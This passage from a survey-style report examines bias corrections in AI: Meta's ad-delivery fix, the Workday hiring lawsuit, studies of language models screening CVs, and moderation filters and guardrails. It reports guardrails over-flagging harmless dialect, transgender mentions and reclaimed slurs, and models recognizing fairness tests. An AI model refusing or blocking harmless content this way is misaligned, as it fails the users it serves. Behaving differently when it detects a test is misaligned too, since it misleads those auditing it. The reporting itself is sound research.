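Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately and legislators to consider giving independent researchers access to vendors' data. However, fewer than half of the pymetrics positions had enough data on Black applicants for a separate test. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover more protected groups, and they want the city to keep every audit in a public archive with the tool's version number. Some employers had replaced their first audit with the next one at the same web address, which made it hard to see what had changed.

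### A correction built to meet an agreed metric

Committing to a metric in advance doesn't help if the metric leaves out something important. In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of discriminatory housing advertising. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad on Facebook or Instagram, but Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it. Earlier research had shown that these algorithms could skew an ad's audience by race or gender even when the advertiser's choices were neutral.

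Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to. For each ad, the system calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

The shares are of impressions, which are counted each time Meta shows an ad. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible impressions but 40% and 60% of the actual impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When the variance is too large, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to show the ad to particular users. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender in 91.7% of ads, and by estimated race in 81%.

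The correction worked by this metric. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer verified that the company had met the agreed standards. But Meta pays the reviewer, who works from summary figures Meta supplies and receives no information about what the ads cost.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as college courses and insurance. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that the correction would apply to it. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% in every uncorrected ad and below 10% in every corrected one. This result partly follows from the method, because Imana and colleagues didn't know the eligible shares and estimated them from the average audience of the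 corrected ads.

Their findings about cost and audience size don't depend on that estimate. With the same budget, the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. The settlement doesn't prevent this, since it concerns only the mix of people who see an ad. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 people, 400 of them Black. If a correction raises the Black share from 40% to 45% but reduces the total to 902, the ad reaches 406 Black people, only six more than before, and 104 fewer people from other groups.

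The correction can also leave both groups worse off. Imana and colleagues closely examined one hair-product ad that the uncorrected system showed mainly to Black women. In four of six tests, fewer people in each group saw the ad after the correction, an example of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize. But because this ad initially skewed toward Black users, it doesn't show what happens when a housing ad mostly fails to reach them. The higher cost matters for housing ads too, because a landlord's budget will reach fewer people.

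The settlement's metric has other gaps. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. Small and large ads also count equally toward the target. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so if housing ads are similar, Meta could leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet the target for race. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, but they recommend counting people and setting separate targets for ads of different sizes. The advocacy group Upturn (2025) adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits.

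Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 60–65% for the uncorrected ad and about 43–44% for the version declared as housing. They also tried an alternative that divides an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers, so equality didn't require the loss of audience.

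### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US lawsuit may clarify who is responsible when hiring software discriminates. Mobley, the job seeker who sued, claims that Workday's screening software blocked applications to more than 100 jobs before employers could consider them, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. The suit alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

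Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. The court rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of employers that delegate screening to it, according to the law firm Akin in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday also argues that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive says two federal appeals courts have taken that position.

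No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and reject wider class actions that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, since customers choose whether to turn on the disputed features. The company also says the court would have to examine its role job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

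Looking at each job separately can reveal disparities to an auditor that pooling hides, but if applicants had to sue over each job separately, a pattern across employers would be much harder to prove. A hearing on both of Workday's requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027. The age claim also has a more basic problem with evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case don't include it.

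## Has training against bias changed how language models judge job candidates?

The plaintiffs in the Workday case can analyze only the records they obtain. Language models are easier to test, because anyone with access to a model can send it thousands of invented CVs and compare its answers. Researchers who have done this mostly find that post-training changed how models treat race and gender, often so much that the models favor the groups the training was meant to protect. Post-training has done less to reduce bias against disabled and older candidates.

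### One CV, two names

Kline and co-authors sent fictitious applications to large companies, following a long line of experiments in which economists vary a detail on paired résumés, such as the name, and count the replies. In a well-known experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. The résumés were otherwise the same, so the gap must come from the names or from something employers inferred from them, such as social class.

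Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, making 24,024 pairs per model. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

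As in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The table shows seven of the models. A plus sign marks a gap in favor of White or male candidates, and an asterisk a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

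| Model | Release | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

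Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favored Black names, two favored them by margins that could be due to chance given the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favored women.

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap found among human employers. The gap is similar in percentage points, but the model said yes to 91% of candidates, so White names got only about 2% more callbacks, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago. The 2023 end of the trend also depends on this one model. The researchers suggest that developers first overcorrected and then approached neutrality as their methods matured. That explanation fits OpenAI's models but not GLM-5.1, the newest model tested.

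Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, but these differences favored Black and White names almost equally often. Some of them may be random variation.

### The same models before and after post-training

Comparing old and new models can't show what caused the change, because developers also changed the training text and model size. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gets closer to the cause by comparing ten models with their own versions from before post-training. In all, it tests 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment.

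Each model read a job description and two CVs and had to choose one. The candidates differed in their qualifications and also in gender, race and disability, which the CVs stated outright. From 70,800 choices per model, the researchers estimated how much each trait and qualification counted:

log(odds of choosing the first candidate) = sum of weight × difference between the candidates

Across the 20 post-trained models, being a woman had a weight of 0.119, which multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by e^0.119, or 1.13. A woman would therefore win about 53 times in 100 against a man with an identical CV. The researchers describe this as choosing women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In the same terms, the models chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than nondisabled ones.

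The next table applies the same conversion to the ten matched models.

| Choice between two otherwise identical candidates | Wins per 100 before post-training | Wins per 100 after | Reported increase in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6 | 53.2 | 396% |
| Black against White | 50.5 | 52.4 | 413% |
| Disabled against nondisabled | 49.1 | 47.8 | 152% |

The percentages in the last column are large because the starting effects were tiny. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, and post-training raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. A model that chooses less randomly will act more consistently on any preference it already had, so the weights on race and gender might have grown even if the training had taught it nothing about either.

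Expressing each trait in years of education is one way to allow for this. On the published weights, being a woman was worth 1.2 extra years before post-training and 1.3 after it, while being Black was worth 0.9 before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9, and it also fell relative to every other qualification. The figures from before post-training are rough because the weights were so small. Still, the comparison suggests that much of what Wang and colleagues call amplification is models becoming more decisive about everything. However, a disabled candidate does fare worse than before against a nondisabled candidate with the same CV.

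### Why disabled candidates fare worst

The models in each matched pair share an architecture and, in nearly every case, the same original training, so comparing them gives good evidence that post-training as a whole caused the changes. The comparison can't show which part was responsible. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues used Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose developer publishes all its training data.

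Researchers used a language model to sort 110,295 safety conversations from Olmo 3's post-training data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among conversations that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. In the largest Olmo model, post-training shifted the effect of the word "disabled" toward rejection at the final stage of processing, but shifted the effects of gender and race toward acceptance.

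This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. It comes from one family of models, and the safety conversations make up about 5% of the post-training examples. Wang and colleagues didn't run the obvious test, which would be to retrain a model with more material about disability.

The penalty is worse for disabled people with no work experience. The post-trained models were about 11% less likely to choose a disabled candidate whose CV listed none, compared with 7% when the CV listed some. The models' written comments can also be harmful. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) audited six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios and found that harms such as tokenism rose sharply for disabled candidates who also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste.

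Human employers appear to treat disabled and Black applicants much more harshly than the models do. Wang and colleagues take their main benchmark from a review of 169 field experiments between 2005 and 2020, in which disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses than comparable applicants, Black applicants got 32% fewer, and women got 4% more. Other field studies found smaller penalties, about 26% for disability and 9% for race. The percentages for humans and models aren't strictly comparable, since the employers decided whether to answer an application and the models had to pick one of two candidates. But the models' 6% disability penalty is well below both human figures for disability, and the models preferred Black candidates, whereas employers penalized them.

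### A penalty for age

Neither of these studies tested age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) did, in a similar comparison of ten models before and after post-training. Names signaled the candidates' race and gender, and graduation dates signaled their age.

Post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate relative to younger applicants' by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the penalty grew in eight of the ten models. In IBM's Granite 4, the penalty rose from zero to 10 points. Bone and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and traced the increase to the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That stage also improved the model's judgment of qualifications more than any other.

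The shifts toward Black and female candidates were only 1.1 to 1.5 points, and a few models accounted for much of them. In Gemma 3 and Granite 4, post-training worked as a correction should, nearly eliminating a penalty of about 7 points against Black applicants. Without these two models, the average shift on race was close to zero.

Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would choose them less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models had become better at recognizing the same strong candidates. After post-training, older applicants were excluded more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%). If most employers in a field used such models, older applicants would be more likely to face repeated rejections like those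 at pymetrics.

### Names, labels and newer models

Wang and colleagues found that every post-trained model they tested favored women, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gao and colleagues found no gender gap in that same model. So the age of the models can't explain all of the disagreement, although GPT-5.4-mini is newer than any OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues tested.

The two studies used different tests. A slight preference changes a yes-or-no answer only for candidates near the cutoff, but it can decide any forced choice between closely matched candidates. Wang and colleagues also stated each candidate's race and gender, while Gao and colleagues left the model to infer race from a name. Bone and colleagues used forced choices with names and found little consistent shift on race or gender, which suggests that this second difference matters more. An experiment that changed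 only the cue, with the same models and CVs, would settle it.

In the most thorough test of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

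Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognize when they are being tested. When four candidates had identical files and different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so they may have ranked the candidates equally just because their files were the same. The ranking results therefore come from disguised tests, in which the files varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time. In the disguised hiring tests, any penalty for Black names was smaller than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking, while being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place.

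*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found no significant overall effect of caste-associated Indian surnames in four recent open models. Individual scores could still differ widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications from an IT worker's CV, one model gave it 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers chose such cases afterwards from a very large number of scores, and other cases went the opposite way, so these are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

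These results are reassuring about names. They say less about race conveyed by other cues, such as dialect, and nothing about disability or age.

### Preferred for the job, offered less money

A model can favor women when deciding whom to hire but disadvantage them when setting pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, by asking whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and they usually rated her as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The pay gap across industries was under three cents on the dollar, and the largest gap was 11 cents, in one model's offers for consulting jobs.

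In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pay gap in a larger study. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, to estimate a salary for each while acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

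Part of this gap comes from the words used to describe the candidate, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the male-coded words raised the salary estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised it in three of the four models when acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one when acting as a senior expert.

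Neither study explains why the results for hiring and pay differ. One possibility is that a question about whom to hire resembles the discrimination cases that developers train models to handle, while a question about salary leads the model to predict market pay, which is lower for women.

### The wording of the job ad

The wording of a job ad can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women's average score was 6.72 when the ad used competitive language and 7.53 when it used language about cooperation and support, while men's scores barely changed.

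For race, each ad had two versions. One promised equal opportunity and welcomed underrepresented candidates, and the other stressed "cultural fit" and polish.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive ad | "Cultural fit" ad | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty on non-White candidates and the low White score under inclusive ads as "prosocial overcorrection". But White candidates had the lowest average under both ads. The "cultural fit" wording removed most of the other groups' advantage but did not reverse it. The employer also asked for underrepresented candidates in the inclusive ads, so their higher scores may partly reflect the model following that request.

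### Can a prompt fix it?

The easiest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple test with a CV and a question, the instructions almost eliminated race and gender gaps.

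The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to favor Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap in this setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting only the top 10% of candidates.

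Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

Gerszberg and colleagues also found that anti-bias prompts worked inconsistently. Asking the models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company description, so their results don't show whether newer models would stay even-handed in the settings that exposed bias in older ones.

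### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model itself. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on texts about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. Whenever the model later read a CV, they reset its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

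new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the race direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the CV's position along it and b is the midpoint. If texts about one group have an average position of 4 and texts about the other average 2, every CV's position is set to 3, and nothing else about its activations changes. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the realistic tests, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced bias when the CV signaled race by mentioning a historically Black college rather than through a name. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

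An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks also addressed only race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), so a penalty for age or disability could remain.

Employers could instead delete names before the model sees a CV, but racial groups may still get different outcomes. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave nine language models about 10,000 real applications without names or other personal details. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product that scored 0.96. As with the pymetrics figures, the applicants differed in many ways, so the gaps may come from qualifications, proxies for race in the text, or both.

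### Is a gap that favors minorities a bias or a remedy?

Under the neutral definition that Danks and London use, a preference for Black or female candidates is a bias relative to equal treatment. People disagree about whether it is also wrong.

Gao and colleagues think that a gap in either direction is unfair. A White man who loses an interview because of his name has the same complaint as a Black woman who loses one because of hers, since the same CV would have succeeded under another name. Kitahara and Yamaguchi add that adverse-impact rules apply whichever group is disadvantaged.

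One reply is that identical CVs may not indicate identical ability. If Black applicants face more obstacles at school and in earlier jobs, someone who achieved the same record despite them may be the stronger candidate. Economists have found that some human evaluators reason this way. The models in Wang and colleagues' study behaved similarly in one respect, giving women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such inferences are accurate.

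Others might defend the gap as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. The field experiments support this less than they seem to, because they measured discrimination in screening, which the model takes over. A neutral model would already remove that penalty, so this defense works only if there is discrimination at another stage, such as the interview. Suppose a neutral model sends 500 Black and 500 White applicants to managers who hire 16% of the Black applicants and 20% of the White ones. The firm then hires 80 Black and 100 White applicants. If the model slightly favors Black applicants and sends 520 Black and 480 White applicants, the firm hires about 83 and 96, and the difference in hires shrinks from 20 to about 13.

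The preference can therefore be a bias in how it treats individuals and still partly remedy discrimination against groups. But it is a poorly targeted remedy, because its size depends on the model, the wording of the ad and the company description in the prompt, and it doesn't distinguish managers who discriminate from those who don't. A firm that wanted to compensate for discrimination could openly choose how much to compensate and defend that choice, as Corbett-Davies and Goel ask of anyone who departs from a single cutoff. It would also have to decide which groups to help. In the human benchmarks that Wang and colleagues use, disabled applicants face the largest penalty of the three groups, but post-training has mostly helped the other two.

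## How have filters and equal-treatment rules introduced errors of their own?

Beyond hiring, developers try to correct bias in language models by filtering out offensive text, training the models not to express prejudice, and instructing them to treat groups alike. These corrections have caused errors of their own, often harming the people the developers wanted to protect.

### Filters that mistook a dialect for abuse

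Websites use filters to catch abusive comments, and AI developers use similar ones to clean the text that models learn from. Many filters learn from examples that people have labeled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labeled tweets. They found that crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it contained words typical of African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans.

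Filters trained on these tweets learned the same association. One of them flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in English more typical of White users. These figures count only tweets that the crowd workers had labeled inoffensive, so they leave out any harmless AAE tweets that the workers had mislabeled. Perspective, a popular commercial filter, similarly gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and the standard English version less than 10%.

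The workers were less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend anyone when they had more context. They said yes 42.5% of the time without added context, 33.1% when the researchers told them the tweet's dialect, and 30.1% when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely race. The "true" labels therefore depended on what the workers knew about the speaker. The answers given with more context weren't necessarily more accurate, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

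Some developers instead use a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Dodge and co-authors found that lists of sexual terms also removed non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities. Also in 2021, Xu and co-authors reported that several methods for making language models less toxic made them worse at handling AAE and text that mentions minorities. The methods relied on toxicity data that linked such text with abuse.

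### What newer filters flag

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries in 2024 and found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A filter can easily learn to do this from its training data. Suppose 60 of every 100 training comments that mention Muslims are hateful, compared with 10 of every 100 other comments. The word "Muslim" is then strong evidence of hate, and a filter that relies on it will flag a harmless remark about a Muslim holiday. It will also miss insults that don't name the group.

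The services differed widely in how often they flagged harmless comments and how often they missed hateful ones. On a partly machine-written set of comments in which most of the hate speech was indirect, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless comments but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's moderation service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. The set included 400 comments about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

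Stranisci and colleagues tested newer filters called guardrails, which are language models that check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The table compares how often three guardrails and one word list flagged sentences from the web that mentioned transgender people with how often they flagged ones that mentioned cisgender people (those who aren't transgender).

| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
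|---|---|---|
| Word list of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are so high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. The gap also doesn't show which flags were wrong, since some of the sentences may have been pornographic. Two student annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept about 90% of those the systems flagged. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the 90% figure probably overstates how often the systems are wrong in ordinary use.

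Slurs are especially difficult because members of a group may use one among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems and Perspective on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, and compared the results with the judgments of annotators from the groups concerned. About 59% of the posts used the slur in this reclaimed sense, so a system could match that accuracy by always answering "reclaimed". Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined the two uses. The systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly all of them agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. One guardrail, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers designed it for chatbot requests rather than social media.

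The task is difficult partly because the answer often isn't in the text. The researchers asked annotators to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but a filter that processes only the post has no way to determine this. Changing the filter's instructions helps somewhat. When Chance and Chang instructed Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts and by 6 points for derogatory ones. They see this as a general loosening rather than better judgment, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. Either way, the change made the filter more likely to miss real abuse.

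### Prejudice against a dialect

A language model can also produce judgments about a text's writer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models tweets in AAE and in standard American English and asked what the person who said them was like. In some tests, the two versions had the same meaning.

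The models linked African American English (AAE) with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", although the prompts never mentioned race. They also made harsher decisions. In one test, they had to sentence a murderer to either life in prison or death, based only on something the defendant had said. They chose death 27.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 22.8% of the time when it was in standard English. Using larger models or training them on human feedback mostly failed to reduce this prejudice.

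A plausible explanation is that post-training mostly teaches models how to respond when race is explicitly the subject. A tweet about staying home to avoid the dishes doesn't look like a question about race, whatever its dialect.

### Reading "black" as a color

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this kind of explanation on Meta's Llama 3 70B, before and after post-training. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and should pair "black" with the negative word about half the time in the implicit prompts.

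| Answers that link "black" with something negative | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training had nearly eliminated the open bias but made the implicit bias much worse. To find out why, the researchers studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or color. The post-trained model favored color, whereas the original model treated the two meanings as about equally likely. The researchers suggest that when a model doesn't register race, it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism.

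They then trained the 8B model on 431 examples, each pairing a prompt that used "black" and "white" ambiguously with an answer that treated the words as referring to race. When they changed only the model's early layers, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and agreement with the explicit statements fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. This is good evidence that recognizing race reduces the bias, and it runs against the usual approach of making a model less sensitive to race.

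It is less clear that the original pairings were racist. When the prompt said explicitly that the words were colors, the 70B model gave almost the same answers (93.6%). When the researchers used typically Black and White first names instead, the figure was only 38.5%, so the model more often gave the negative word to the White name. The model may just have learned to associate the color black with villains and funerals. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. The model got worse by that standard, but the experiment doesn't show that post-training made it more negative about Black people.

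### Do later models repeat these results?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English (AAE). The models gave the AAE tweets worse ratings, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, as a model would when ranking applicants.

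The gap also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which contradicts what Hofmann and colleagues had found. This also casts doubt on the idea that models behave well when race is mentioned explicitly, unless naming a dialect doesn't count as mentioning race. The researchers then trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared them side by side.

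*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a milder effect in six models. After a line like "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with this preference would keep rewriting its user's English, even though the preference isn't a negative judgment of the speaker.

Results for other hidden cues are more encouraging. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models with questions that hint at a person's group through a characteristic instead of naming it. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, and the right response is to say so. GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed almost no bias when the questions named the groups. With hints, all three guessed more often on the unanswerable questions, and Gemini's accuracy on them fell from 97% to 76%.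 But their wrong guesses were less stereotypical than those of openly downloadable models. Together with the tests of names in hiring, this suggests that developers have reduced hidden bias for some cues but not yet for dialect.

### When the right answer treats groups differently

Some corrections fail because they assume that a fair answer never distinguishes between groups. US law has required men but not women to register for the draft. A shop that bans hats can stop an employee from wearing a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab.

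Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences altogether. They built eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, half the questions call for different treatment and half for the same treatment, and the model can choose either group or answer that there is no difference. They use two scores:

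- Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is that same number of right answers, divided by itself plus the number of "same" questions on which the model wrongly picks a group.

A model that picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ scores 0.6 on the first measure, difference awareness. If it also wrongly picks a group on 200 of the "same" questions, it scores 600/800, or 0.75, on the second measure. A model that always answers "no difference" gets every "same" question right but scores zero for difference awareness.

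GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. The researchers then tried four standard debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

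Four of the eight sets concern facts and law, and the other four concern values, where it is less obvious what counts as an error. One of these includes a question about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts from certain groups, and lists "Black Americans" as the right answer. Someone who opposes affirmative action would say that the debiasing prompt improved a model that switched its answer to "neither group". Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values, and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose rather than average all eight.

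Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answer the questions about values in two steps, first deciding whether the situation called for different treatment and then choosing an answer. This two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

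However, the models were poor at the first step, telling which questions called for different treatment. Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every set that way, when only half belonged there. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 96.7% of the questions on affirmative action and 10.6% of those on cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always answers "different" can get a high score for difference awareness, because that score ignores the "same" questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it. On two of the four sets, the models' final answers changed little when they were given either the correct first-step answer or the wrong one.

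### Gemini's historical pictures

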